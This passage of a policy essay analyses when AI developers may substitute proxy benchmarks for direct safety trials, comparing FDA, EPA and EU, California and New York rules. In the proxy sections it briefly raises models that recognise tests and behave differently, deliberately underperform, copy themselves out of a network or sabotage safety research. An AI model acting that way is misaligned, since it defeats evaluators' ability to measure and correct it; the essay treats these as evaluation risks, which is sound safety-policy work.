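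But the FDA also had an easier question to answer, because outsiders can see that infecting volunteers with smallpox would be wrong without looking at a company's accounts. AI developers will sometimes have an equally clear case, for example when a test would require a real pathogen. More often they will say that a trial would take too long, cost too much or recruit too few people, and these claims depend on information that the developer holds. The record therefore supports the third premise for obstacles that an outsider can see, but for claims about time and money it does so only if the law lists the acceptable grounds, the developer has to provide documents, and someone reads every case before release.

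A showing for an AI model would have to contain at least the following.

1. **The question and the missing test.** The developer states the target quantity and describes the most direct test it considered, including which model, which users, what conditions and what result would count as dangerous. A statement that "human trials are infeasible" is too vague to check.
2. **The obstacle, from a closed list.** The developer says which permitted ground applies and supplies evidence that an outsider can verify, such as replies from laboratories, a refusal of permission or a calculation of how many participants the trial would need. Lack of data would not be on the list.
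3. **A record of attempts.** This includes when the developer first foresaw the need for the test, what it did to prepare, and whether it tried to share a trial with other companies or asked a government laboratory for help.
4. **The alternatives in between.** If the developer cannot run a full laboratory trial, it explains why it also cannot run a smaller one, or a trial of the most difficult step. Without this requirement, a developer could prove that the best test is impossible and then use the worst.
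5. **The case for the proxy.** The developer explains why the substitute should predict the target quantity and where it might fail. If two proxies disagree, it uses the more worrying result, as the FDA did in setting the dose of tecovirimat.
6. **A plan for better evidence.** The developer prepares a study that can begin as soon as the obstacle disappears or the model is in use. The maker of raxibacumab submitted a protocol in advance so that doctors could collect data in an anthrax emergency.
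7. **An end date.** The showing specifies when it expires and which events would end it sooner, such as a new laboratory opening or a trial of a similar model giving an unexpected result.
8. **Access for checking.** The judge can see the underlying data and interview the people who ran the tests. The developer publishes a summary that leaves out dangerous details, and tells customers and the public that it did not run the direct test, much as drug companies must tell patients about animal evidence.

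The developer should submit the items about the question, the obstacle and the alternatives before it runs the proxy. The judge can then decide whether the plan is acceptable while there is still time to change it. This also stops the developer from seeing several proxy results and then building its case around the most favorable one.

A regulator could rule out some direct tests for all developers. It might prohibit companies from testing with real pathogens, as the FDA has in effect done for human trials of smallpox drugs. Each developer would then only have to explain its choice among the remaining tests.

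### Where the analogies fail

The Animal Rule covers products meant to protect people in a disaster. The FDA has a good public-health reason to accept proxies for these products, because demanding too much evidence could leave people without a drug when an attack comes. Whoever judges an AI developer's claim that direct tests are infeasible can usually be stricter. Demanding too much evidence about an AI model would delay its benefits, but it would not leave people without a defence in an emergency unless defenders urgently needed that particular model.

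The condition about mechanism would also be hard to meet. Scientists knew which viral protein tecovirimat blocks and that related viruses share it, but no one has a comparable explanation of how benchmark scores relate to novices' success. An AI regulator that copied the condition literally would have to reject nearly every proxy.

Unlike a chemical or an aircraft, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. An aircraft evacuation analysis may be wrong for other reasons.

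The number of cases is more encouraging. If five leading developers each released four important models a year, and each model needed one showing for each of four risks, a regulator would receive 80 showings a year. That is far more than the FDA's 19 approvals in more than two decades, but a well-staffed office could read them all, which ECHA cannot do with its chemical files. Released models also reach many users at once, so evidence about real use would arrive much sooner than it does for a drug in an emergency stockpile.

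The speed of AI development is the greatest difficulty. Tecovirimat was the same molecule in 2018 as when researchers first identified it, so every study added to the evidence about a single product. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November. If a regulator took 60 days to review a showing of infeasibility for the first model, it would finish at about the time the second came out. Developers can also change what a model can do between releases by giving it new tools or better supporting software.

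Obstacles usually change more slowly than models do. If every suitable laboratory is full until next summer, the September and November models face the same obstacle. The regulator could therefore review the obstacle once, let the finding last for up to a year, and require new proxy results and a new argument about them for each model. The developer would avoid repeated paperwork, and the reviewer could concentrate on the new model. The approach would fail if a new model were so much more capable that old proxies no longer distinguished safe from dangerous, as has already happened with most of the biology benchmarks. The regulator should then withdraw the earlier finding and ask again whether a direct test is possible, because the developer would have no adequate proxy to use instead.

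## What AI laws and company policies ask for now

The European Union, California and New York all have laws that cover the most capable AI models, but none requires a developer to use the most direct safety test available or show that it cannot. The EU comes closest. It expects developers to test their models and, in one situation, to explain why they did not use outside testers. California and New York mainly require companies to publish and follow their own safety policies, so each company can choose its own tests. If the second premise is right, and developers with a free choice tend to choose proxies that cost less or make their models look safer, these laws do little to stop them.

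### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that rival the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists duties to notify the Commission, reduce risks and report incidents.

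The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes the code as voluntary and confirms that following it is an adequate way to comply with the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

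The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply in other ways. Either way, since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, access models and have them recalled. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects leading developers to test their models.

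The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* opens with guiding principles. Under one of these, recital (a), developers will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond established best practice.

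Like the direct-first rule, this principle sets a demanding default and allows a narrow exception. But a state-of-the-art test can still be indirect. A new set of secret, carefully written virology questions might be the best benchmark available and still measure what a model knows rather than how much it helps a novice.

The EU principle also has a different exception, which applies when a simpler test can settle the question, even if the better test is feasible. If a model clearly failed a subtask that any attacker would need it to do, its developer could stop there, whereas the direct-first rule would still require a trial if one were feasible. The EU principle is therefore closer to the aviation rule, which accepts analysis that is as informative as a full evacuation. In biology, the exception now helps leading developers little because their models pass most of the simple tests.

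Measure 3.2, which governs testing, requires state-of-the-art evaluations that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". It gives question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, human uplift studies and simulations as examples, without ranking them. Another example is "proxy evaluations for classified materials", for cases where the real information is secret. A developer can use such a proxy without showing that it asked a government agency to test the model with the real material.

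The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, could still use the measure to demand more direct tests. The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate how likely and severe the harm is. The AI Office could argue that multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for estimating a novice's chance of making a pathogen. A developer could reply that Measure 3.4 also accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate", which is much easier to defend with benchmark results. The text supports both readings, so whether developers must run more direct tests depends largely on how the AI Office applies it.

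### What the Code requires of a test

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. A result has internal validity if it is accurate within the test setting, and external validity if it can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The chapter therefore treats every evaluation as a proxy to some extent, much as Guilford treated every measurement as indirect.

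A developer can demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the differences would include the harmless virus, the fully equipped laboratory and the separate tasks. Listing the differences is useful, but to justify a proxy the developer should also explain which of them could change the result and in which direction.

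Another weakness of the definition is that it concerns how the model behaves and not what people achieve with it. As the medical study by Bean and colleagues showed, a test could predict a model's replies perfectly and still mislead a regulator about its users. Measure 3.2 partly makes up for this by listing a model's "effects" among the things developers may assess.

The requirement for internal validity may even favour benchmarks over human trials. The chapter's examples of good practice include large samples and adequate statistical power. A benchmark with hundreds of questions can easily meet these conditions, whereas the laboratory trial had too little statistical power. A developer that wanted to avoid trials could correctly point out that its benchmark results were much more precise. The AI Office would then have to decide how much precision to give up for directness, and the chapter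 gives no guidance on this.

Samwald and colleagues are stricter about the conditions in which developers test a model. Under Appendix 3.2, developers must work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would. They must also test the model with the kinds of tools and supporting software they expect it to have in use. These requirements make the test more like real use in one respect, even when it is still a benchmark. The first test of GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws would not have met them.

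Testers must also have enough time. According to Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most risks and methods. The sessions in the laboratory trial took eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. The 20-day figure is an example of a minimum, so a developer cannot use it to refuse a longer study. But a company that builds its release schedule around four weeks of testing will have no room for a laboratory trial, and may later cite lack of time as an obstacle.

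### Models that resemble a safe one

The chapter reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on a particular risk. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

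This is sensible when someone has tested the earlier model directly, as in the two-model comparison NIST describes. But Samwald and colleagues do not require a direct test of the earlier model, which they call the safe reference model.

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having completed the chapter's own assessment. The developer must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. In an accompanying statement, the drafters name OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at that time. Researchers have since run novice trials with models of that generation, but the main laboratory result was too imprecise to establish that these models were safe.

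Small increases could also add up. Developers may disregard a minor increase in ability if it doesn't materially increase the risk, and a newer model can become a reference once it has completed the full assessment. If each model scores two points higher than its reference and then becomes the reference for the next, the fifth new model will score ten points higher than the original, even though no single comparison found an increase of more than two. The chapter's requirement for a wide safety margin should prevent this, but a simpler safeguard would be to compare every new model with the last one that had a direct test.

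Anthropic's policy on omitting uplift trials follows similar logic. In both cases, the exemption mostly applies to smaller or cheaper models, because a company's new flagship usually scores higher than its predecessor and so doesn't qualify.

### Where the Code requires an explanation

Of the EU rules, Appendix 3.5 comes closest to requiring developers to show infeasibility. Developers must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, unless the exemption for similar models applies or they searched early and still could not appoint anyone. Measure 7.4 requires a developer without outside evaluators to justify their absence in the Model Report it submits to the AI Office for each model.

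This provision concerns who tests the model, not how direct the tests are. A multiple-choice benchmark run by an outside firm satisfies it, but an excellent laboratory trial run by the developer alone does not. Its structure could still be adapted to direct tests with few changes.

| Element | The Code on outside evaluators | The same provision for direct tests |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk | The developer runs the most direct test available for each serious risk |
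| Effort before an exception | An early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, and prompt notice to any evaluators found | Early requests to laboratories, government agencies and other developers, with their replies on file |
| Effect on the decision | The developer takes the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable | The developer assumes the highest risk consistent with its remaining evidence |
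| Explanation | A justification in the Model Report | A justification that someone outside the company accepts before release |

Under this provision, a developer that fails to find an evaluator must count the resulting uncertainty against the model in its decision. This gives the developer a reason to search properly, at least if the AI Office checks how much weight the developer gave to that uncertainty. An AI regulator could apply the same principle to a missing trial even if it never adopted the rest of the direct-first rule.

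The Code requires something similar for computer security. An appendix lists specific measures, such as encrypting a model's stored parameters with at least 256-bit security. A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective and the developer justifies it in its Model Report. Samwald and colleagues were evidently willing to set preferred methods and make developers explain departures. They did not do this for tests, probably because security engineers agree much more about good encryption than evaluators do about good tests of biological risk.

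The duty to explain is weaker for an ordinary choice between tests. Under Measure 10.1, developers keep a justification for relying on a particular method and provide it if the AI Office asks. The Model Report must describe every relevant evaluation and its results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. An expert reader could infer from this that the developer had run no uplift study, but the developer would not have to point out the omission or give the reason.

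Two further provisions could discourage developers from relying on weak proxies. Developers must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.1 requires that margin to reflect uncertainties in the assessment, such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. If earlier benchmark results predicted trial results poorly, the margin for the next model should be wider. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report if new developments materially undermine both the external validity of its evaluations and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A trial that contradicted a widely used benchmark might well do this, and every company that relied on the benchmark would then have to reconsider its assessment.

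### Who checks, and when

A developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval. It gives the Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. This is therefore closer to the EU's chemicals law than to the Animal Rule. The AI Office can question a justification, but the public may already be using the model by then.

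The number of showings should be manageable. The drafters said in their statement that they expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 developers. The chapter requires each developer to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If each developer released four important models a year and made one infeasibility showing per risk for each model, the AI Office would receive between 80 and 240 showings a year.

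The drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. That many people could read 240 showings, since each would handle only two or three a year on top of other work. But the drafters also said the office has few staff, who constantly face urgent deadlines. They warned that hundreds of models may soon be trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission narrows the definition, its reviewers could receive far more files than they can read closely, as ECHA did with chemicals.

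The AI Office expects developers to learn from how people use their models after release. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July meeting where the office explained that data on real use can complement pre-release evaluations. Such data could show whether a proxy had predicted real behaviour. It would be less useful for rare, catastrophic misuse, because a year without an attack would be likely even if the model had slightly increased the risk.

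### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026. The State Assembly, in its analysis of the bill, called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

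California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement. The law does not require any specific test. A company can report that no third party took part without giving a reason.

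The definition of the risk gives a clearer idea of what a direct test would be. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do so by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon, for example. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

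That exclusion makes existing public sources the baseline. An uplift study whose control group uses the internet compares the model with that baseline, but a benchmark score alone does not. However, the phrase "expert-level assistance" may refer to the quality of the model's answers. If so, having virologists grade those answers is a fairly direct test, and whether a novice could use them is a separate question. To apply the direct-first rule in California, a regulator would first have to decide whether the law is about the quality of the answers or what a novice could do with them.

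New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version in March. She had objected that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments aligned the law with California's.

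The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a company sets and assesses its thresholds, whereas California requires only a description. The New York law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. The office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to make developers publish their reasons for relying on proxies, but it probably could not make them run a trial, since the law does not require any specific test.

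California and New York can enforce the promises a company makes in its framework, so a promise to run an uplift study for every new flagship model would be legally binding. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that commits to a demanding trial risks a penalty if the trial doesn't happen, while one with a vague framework can change its tests from one model to the next without breaking the law. Companies can change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

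The penalties are small compared with the cost of serious testing. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a trial cost $5 million, the largest fine for skipping it would cost a company less than running it. Bad publicity might deter a large company more than the fine would.

Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might violate this rule by presenting a benchmark as evidence of safety when it knows the benchmark no longer predicts anything useful, but probably not by honestly trusting the benchmark too much.

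### How company policies choose between tests

Because these laws leave so much to company frameworks, those frameworks largely determine which tests developers run. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework combines automated "scalable evaluations" with "deep dives" by experts. These categories separate tests by how much work they take, not by how direct they are. A deep dive could be a laboratory study with novices or a review of a model's answers by specialists, which is much less direct.

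Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't rank tests by directness either. Its reason for omitting some uplift trials applies to a whole class of models, so an outsider can't use it to check the decision about any one model. Anthropic explained more specifically why it would drop the DNA design test that it ran on Mythos 5.1. The direct-first rule would require developers to explain just as specifically why they don't run certain trials, as well as why they abandon proxies.

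Mythos 5.1 also raises a problem with the rule's wording, because Anthropic applied the protections against biological weapons without being sure that the model needed them. Under the direct-first rule, the company would still have to run a trial or prove that it could not, even though a worrying result might not have changed what it did. The rule could reasonably excuse a developer that assumes the worst plausible result and protects the model accordingly. The developer would then have to test the protections directly instead, to show that they were strong enough for that result.

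Competition can weaken a company's policy even when its tests are good. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover what a developer may do if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. According to CADE, the AI Office insisted at the July meeting that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A rule that requires developers to show that direct tests are infeasible would need a similar limit. Otherwise a developer could argue that it had no time for a trial because a rival had released a model without one, and the rival could use the same argument for its next release.

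### Why lawmakers have avoided naming tests

Lawmakers have some good reasons to leave the choice of test open. If a 2023 law had required biology quizzes, developers would now be running tests that leading models nearly always pass. Samwald and colleagues therefore allow better methods to replace older ones. Under recital (f), a developer that can achieve equal or better safety more efficiently by other means should receive recognition for advancing the state of the art.

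The direct-first rule avoids part of this problem because it doesn't name a test, so the duty changes as better tests appear. But this makes the rule more vulnerable to Hochul's objection about specificity, since a developer cannot know in advance whether a regulator will consider a six-month trial "available", or which of two imperfect tests the regulator will consider more direct.

A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing guidance for each risk that describes the target quantity, the most direct tests currently available and the obstacles it would accept as reasons for using a proxy. The EU chapter's drafters suggested reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. A list of tests would need more frequent updates, mostly through the continuing guidance, because the main biology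 benchmarks can lose their value in less than two years.

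## What a proxy must show before it can stand in

A developer with a good reason for not running a direct test still needs other evidence. The fourth premise is that relying on a proxy is safer when its justification has been accepted. Writing a justification doesn't change the model, so it helps only if it leads developers to choose better proxies or allows a judge to reject bad ones. Whether it does either depends on what the developer has to prove.

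### Ruling danger out and confirming it

Developers mostly use proxies to argue that a model which fails the proxy task is safe enough to release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this argument holds only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model can cause the harm in a way the evaluators did not foresee, it can fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

NIST adds that when red teams use proxy tasks to attack a model's safeguards, the proxy should be at least as easy as the harmful task it replaces, counting any difficulty that the safeguards add. A filter might block a red team's plain questions about a harmless virus but miss a disguised question about a dangerous one. The proxy would then be harder than the real task, and the red team's failure would be weak evidence that the safeguards prevent the real harm.

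A model may fail an easier task and still be able to do a harder one that doesn't depend on it. A person who can do something difficult can usually do easier things in the same field, but models' abilities are less even, and a model that writes excellent software may misread a simple diagram. A developer should therefore show both that the proxy is easy enough and that the dangerous task depends on it.

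A proxy that meets both conditions may still be poor at confirming danger. Every model that could help to make a pathogen can explain what a virus is, but so can thousands of harmless models. NIST warns that cheap early benchmarks may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. A proxy can confirm danger only if success at it is sufficient, or nearly sufficient, for success at the dangerous task. A trial in which novices grow a harmless virus only when they have the model's help comes much closer to meeting that requirement.

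The justification should therefore specify whether the proxy is meant to show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous.

### Declare the assumptions or stop

Necessity is one of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart would have developers publish and justify. For an existing model, they identify three main ones:

1. The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones.
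3. The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. One is that certain warning signs always appear before the dangerous abilities do. Another is that developers would have to add enough computing power between the first signs and the dangerous abilities for evaluators to notice the warning in time.

For high-risk systems, development could continue only if outside experts concluded that the assumptions hold with very high probability. Developers should still run tests whose assumptions they cannot justify, because the results may be informative, but they should not cite those tests as evidence of safety.

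Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions for human misuse, if evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as malicious people do. Evaluators can also give themselves an advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training and fine-tuning it on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If the evaluators still fail, an attacker with less access will probably fail too.

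They are much more doubtful about AI systems that act on their own. Such a system might find a route that no human has noticed and that requires none of the tested abilities. Evaluators would also have to find the limit of what the system can do, even if it deliberately underperforms.

This doubt seems justified for any claim that a model is safe in general, but developers may be able to defend narrower claims. A model can't copy itself to an outside computer without getting data out of the developer's network, so a test showing that it can't get data out would rule out that route to harm. But the model might still do harm without leaving the network, for example by sabotaging the company's safety research.

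For loss of control, the proposal would currently stop development because no developer could justify the full list. A direct-first rule that required strong protections whenever direct tests were infeasible would be more lenient, because developers could continue work by relying mainly on those protections, with the proxy as supporting evidence.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute that researchers can measure sooner, such as cholesterol level in place of heart attacks. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a surrogate must predict how the clinical endpoint changes after treatment, and that correlation between the two is not enough.

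The standard example of a failed proxy comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that heart attacks often leave patients with extra heartbeats, which can turn into a deadly rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die, so drugs that suppressed the beats seemed likely to save lives. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, researchers began the trial in 1987, two years after the FDA approved one of the drugs, flecainide, for a different rhythm disorder.

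*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for flecainide and a similar drug, encainide. Of 1,498 patients, 755 took one of the drugs and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of dying (95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times its risk of dying from a rhythm disturbance. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended, but they also caused fatal rhythm disturbances. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended early in 1992, again because of higher mortality.

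The statistician Ross Prentice set out formal criteria for surrogates in 1989, the year CAST's first results appeared. *Informed decision‐making* quotes his definition, which amounts to requiring that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average outcome. The surrogate must also capture the treatment's entire effect. If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, this last condition is roughly

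P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the patient's outcome. Extra heartbeats failed this condition because a patient who had few of them while taking flecainide was in more danger than a similar patient who had few without the drug.

For AI, the condition would mean that two models with the same benchmark score help novices equally, whatever their other differences. Bean and colleagues' experiment on medical advice suggests that exam scores do not meet this condition, since a model's score poorly predicted how well its users did.

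Prentice's criteria are hard to apply. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that a single trial usually has too few patients to show that a surrogate captures the full effect. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes a later approach that requires causal necessity, meaning that a treatment can affect the outcome only if it has also affected the surrogate. This requirement closely resembles Barnett and Thiergart's condition, although medical researchers arrived at it separately.

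Researchers now usually combine many trials to test whether a proxy is valid. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes how the bodies that assess treatments for health systems rank the evidence. A plausible biological mechanism counts least. A correlation across patients counts more, for example if people with fewer extra heartbeats live longer. A correlation across randomised trials counts most, for example if the treatments that reduce extra heartbeats most also save the most lives. Before CAST, extra heartbeats had a plausible mechanism and a correlation across patients, but no trials had shown that suppressing them saved lives.

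Uplift studies could supply the same kinds of evidence. If the novices who did best at a computer in one study also did best in the laboratory, that would show that the two tasks require similar skills, but not that a model that helps with one also helps with the other. To show that, researchers would need many studies that measured both, so they could check whether the models that most improve computer results also most improve laboratory results.

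Vaccaro and colleagues propose a comparison of this kind and suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the real task. They take this figure from standards in behavioural science. The threshold is too low for a decision about pathogens, because a proxy with that correlation would account for only about 6% of the variation in real uplift (0.25² = 0.0625). They used the same threshold in their worked example, where a proxy had an 88% chance of being adequate.

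### Accepting a surrogate on condition of a later trial

The FDA sometimes approves drugs before it has this evidence. Under its accelerated approval programme, it can approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug's effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the agency granted 278 such approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years.

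In 2022, government inspectors found 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, and companies were behind schedule on the trials for 35 of them. Congress responded that year by letting the FDA require companies to have the trial under way before approval and by making it easier to withdraw a drug. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

The FDA's accelerated approval programme accepts a weak proxy because a direct test will follow, whereas the direct-first rule lets a developer use a proxy because it cannot run the direct test. According to RAPS, a professional society for medical regulation professionals, the FDA would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate trial of the drug's clinical benefit were infeasible. When human trials are impossible, the FDA uses the Animal Rule, which sets stricter conditions for the proxy.

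An AI rule could make the same distinction. If a developer only needs more time for a novice trial, a judge might accept a reasonable proxy for a limited release, provided the trial has already begun. If no direct test will ever be possible, the proxy has to meet a higher standard because nothing will correct it later.

The wording of FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) comes close to the direct-first rule. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) quotes it as calling a clinical endpoint "preferred when feasible". Under the draft, a company that uses a surrogate must provide a scientific justification linking the drug's effect on the surrogate to its effect on the clinical endpoint. The guidance is a draft for comment and is not binding.

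Kaltenboeck and colleagues also asked drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other experts what predicts whether an early approval will hold up. They said a large effect on the surrogate was a good sign, but it was a bad sign if a company turned to accelerated approval as a "salvage option" after failing to get enough evidence for full approval. Anyone judging an AI developer's case for using a proxy should be equally wary if the developer turned to it after a direct test gave an unwelcome result.

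### The three-part test for surrogate pollutants

American courts' main test for when a proxy is good enough for environmental regulation comes from the D.C. Circuit's *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). The EPA had limited the total dust from cement kilns instead of setting a separate limit for each hazardous metal in it. A trade association objected that metals made up only about 0.1% of the dust. The EPA put the share at about 1% and had not worked out how much it varied.

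The court still accepted dust as a surrogate. Each unit of dust a filter removes carries some metal with it, so the agency did not need to know exactly how much. In a 2004 case about copper smelters, the D.C. Circuit restated this reasoning as three conditions, which can be loosely adapted to a virology benchmark.

| Condition for dust and metals | Equivalent for a virology benchmark | Does the benchmark meet it? |
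|---|---|---|
| The dust always contains the metals | Any model that can help a novice make a virus has the knowledge that the benchmark tests | Plausibly, if there is no route that avoids the need for this knowledge |
| Dust controls capture the metals along with everything else | Whatever lowers a model's score also reduces the help it gives | Doubtful. Removing virology papers from the training data may lower the score, but a model with internet access can look them up |
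| Plants have no other way to reduce the metals | Nothing except the tested knowledge changes how much help the model gives | No. A model that reads photographs better may help a novice more without scoring any higher on written questions |

Even dust might not always meet the last condition. The court warned in 2000 that dust might stop being a suitable surrogate if a kiln could reduce metals by switching fuels without a matching reduction in dust. In the smelter case, an environmental group argued that two plants had kept metals low by using cleaner ore. The argument failed because both plants had since installed dust controls.

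A benchmark therefore meets at most one of the three conditions, even though the legal test is lenient. The judges asked only whether the agency had acted reasonably, and they did not require it to measure the correlation between dust and metals. They could excuse this because dust physically carries the metals. Benchmark scores have no such physical link to a novice's success, so anyone evaluating an AI proxy should require a measured correlation.

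Later cases show how written reasons help outsiders catch a bad proxy. The D.C. Circuit (2004) rejected the EPA's use of vinyl chloride as a surrogate for all other hazardous pollutants from PVC factories. The agency had pointed to several pages of emissions tables but had not explained which pollutants rose and fell with vinyl chloride. The judges concluded that they could not review a correlation the agency had never described. Reviewers would face the same problem if an AI developer submitted a long list of benchmark scores without explaining how they relate to the danger.

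The EPA used carbon monoxide as a surrogate for a group of organic pollutants from industrial boilers. In *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016), the D.C. Circuit sent the agency back to explain why this was reasonable. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2018), the court found that the record did not support the claim that reducing carbon monoxide below the agency's limit of 130 parts per million would bring no additional benefit. A developer that considers a model harmless below a chosen benchmark score makes a similar claim, and should have to show that the danger really disappears at that score.

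### How much danger remains after a pass

A justification should end with an estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous after the proxy has passed it as safe. As an invented example, suppose 10% of the models that developers submit are dangerous. Suppose also that the proxy passes 2% of the dangerous models (its miss rate) and flags 60% of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate), passing the other 40%.

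1. Dangerous models that pass: 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 of all models.
2. Harmless models that pass: 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.360 of all models.
3. All models that pass: 0.002 + 0.360 = 0.362.
4. Share of passing models that are dangerous: 0.002 / 0.362 = 0.0055, or 0.55%.

A pass therefore reduces the probability of danger from 10% to 0.55%. A flag is much less informative. The proxy correctly flags 9.8% of all models and mistakenly flags 54.0%, so only 15% of flagged models are dangerous (9.8 / 63.8).

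The result depends heavily on the miss rate. If the proxy missed 20% of dangerous models instead of 2%, the chance that a model that passed was dangerous would be 5.3%, almost ten times as high. A justification can prevent this increase if it helps a judge tell the good proxy from the bad one and reject the bad one, in which case the fourth premise holds. If the judge can't tell them apart, a well-written justification may do harm by giving a bad proxy official approval.

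The starting probability matters too. If half of all new models were dangerous, a model that passed the better proxy would have a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. As models become more capable, a pass on the same test becomes less reassuring, even if the test is as accurate as before. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's draft similarly warns that the usual standard of statistical significance may be too weak for a drug that was unlikely to work in the first place.

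Evaluators can't yet establish a miss rate as low as 2% by counting alone. To be 95% confident that a proxy misses no more than 2% of dangerous models, they would need to test it on about 150 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). A claim of a low miss rate therefore has to depend mainly on the argument that the proxy tests something a model needs in order to be dangerous. If that argument is sound and the evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities, the miss rate is close to zero. It is higher if they have elicited those abilities poorly or overlooked a way for a model to be dangerous without what the proxy tests.

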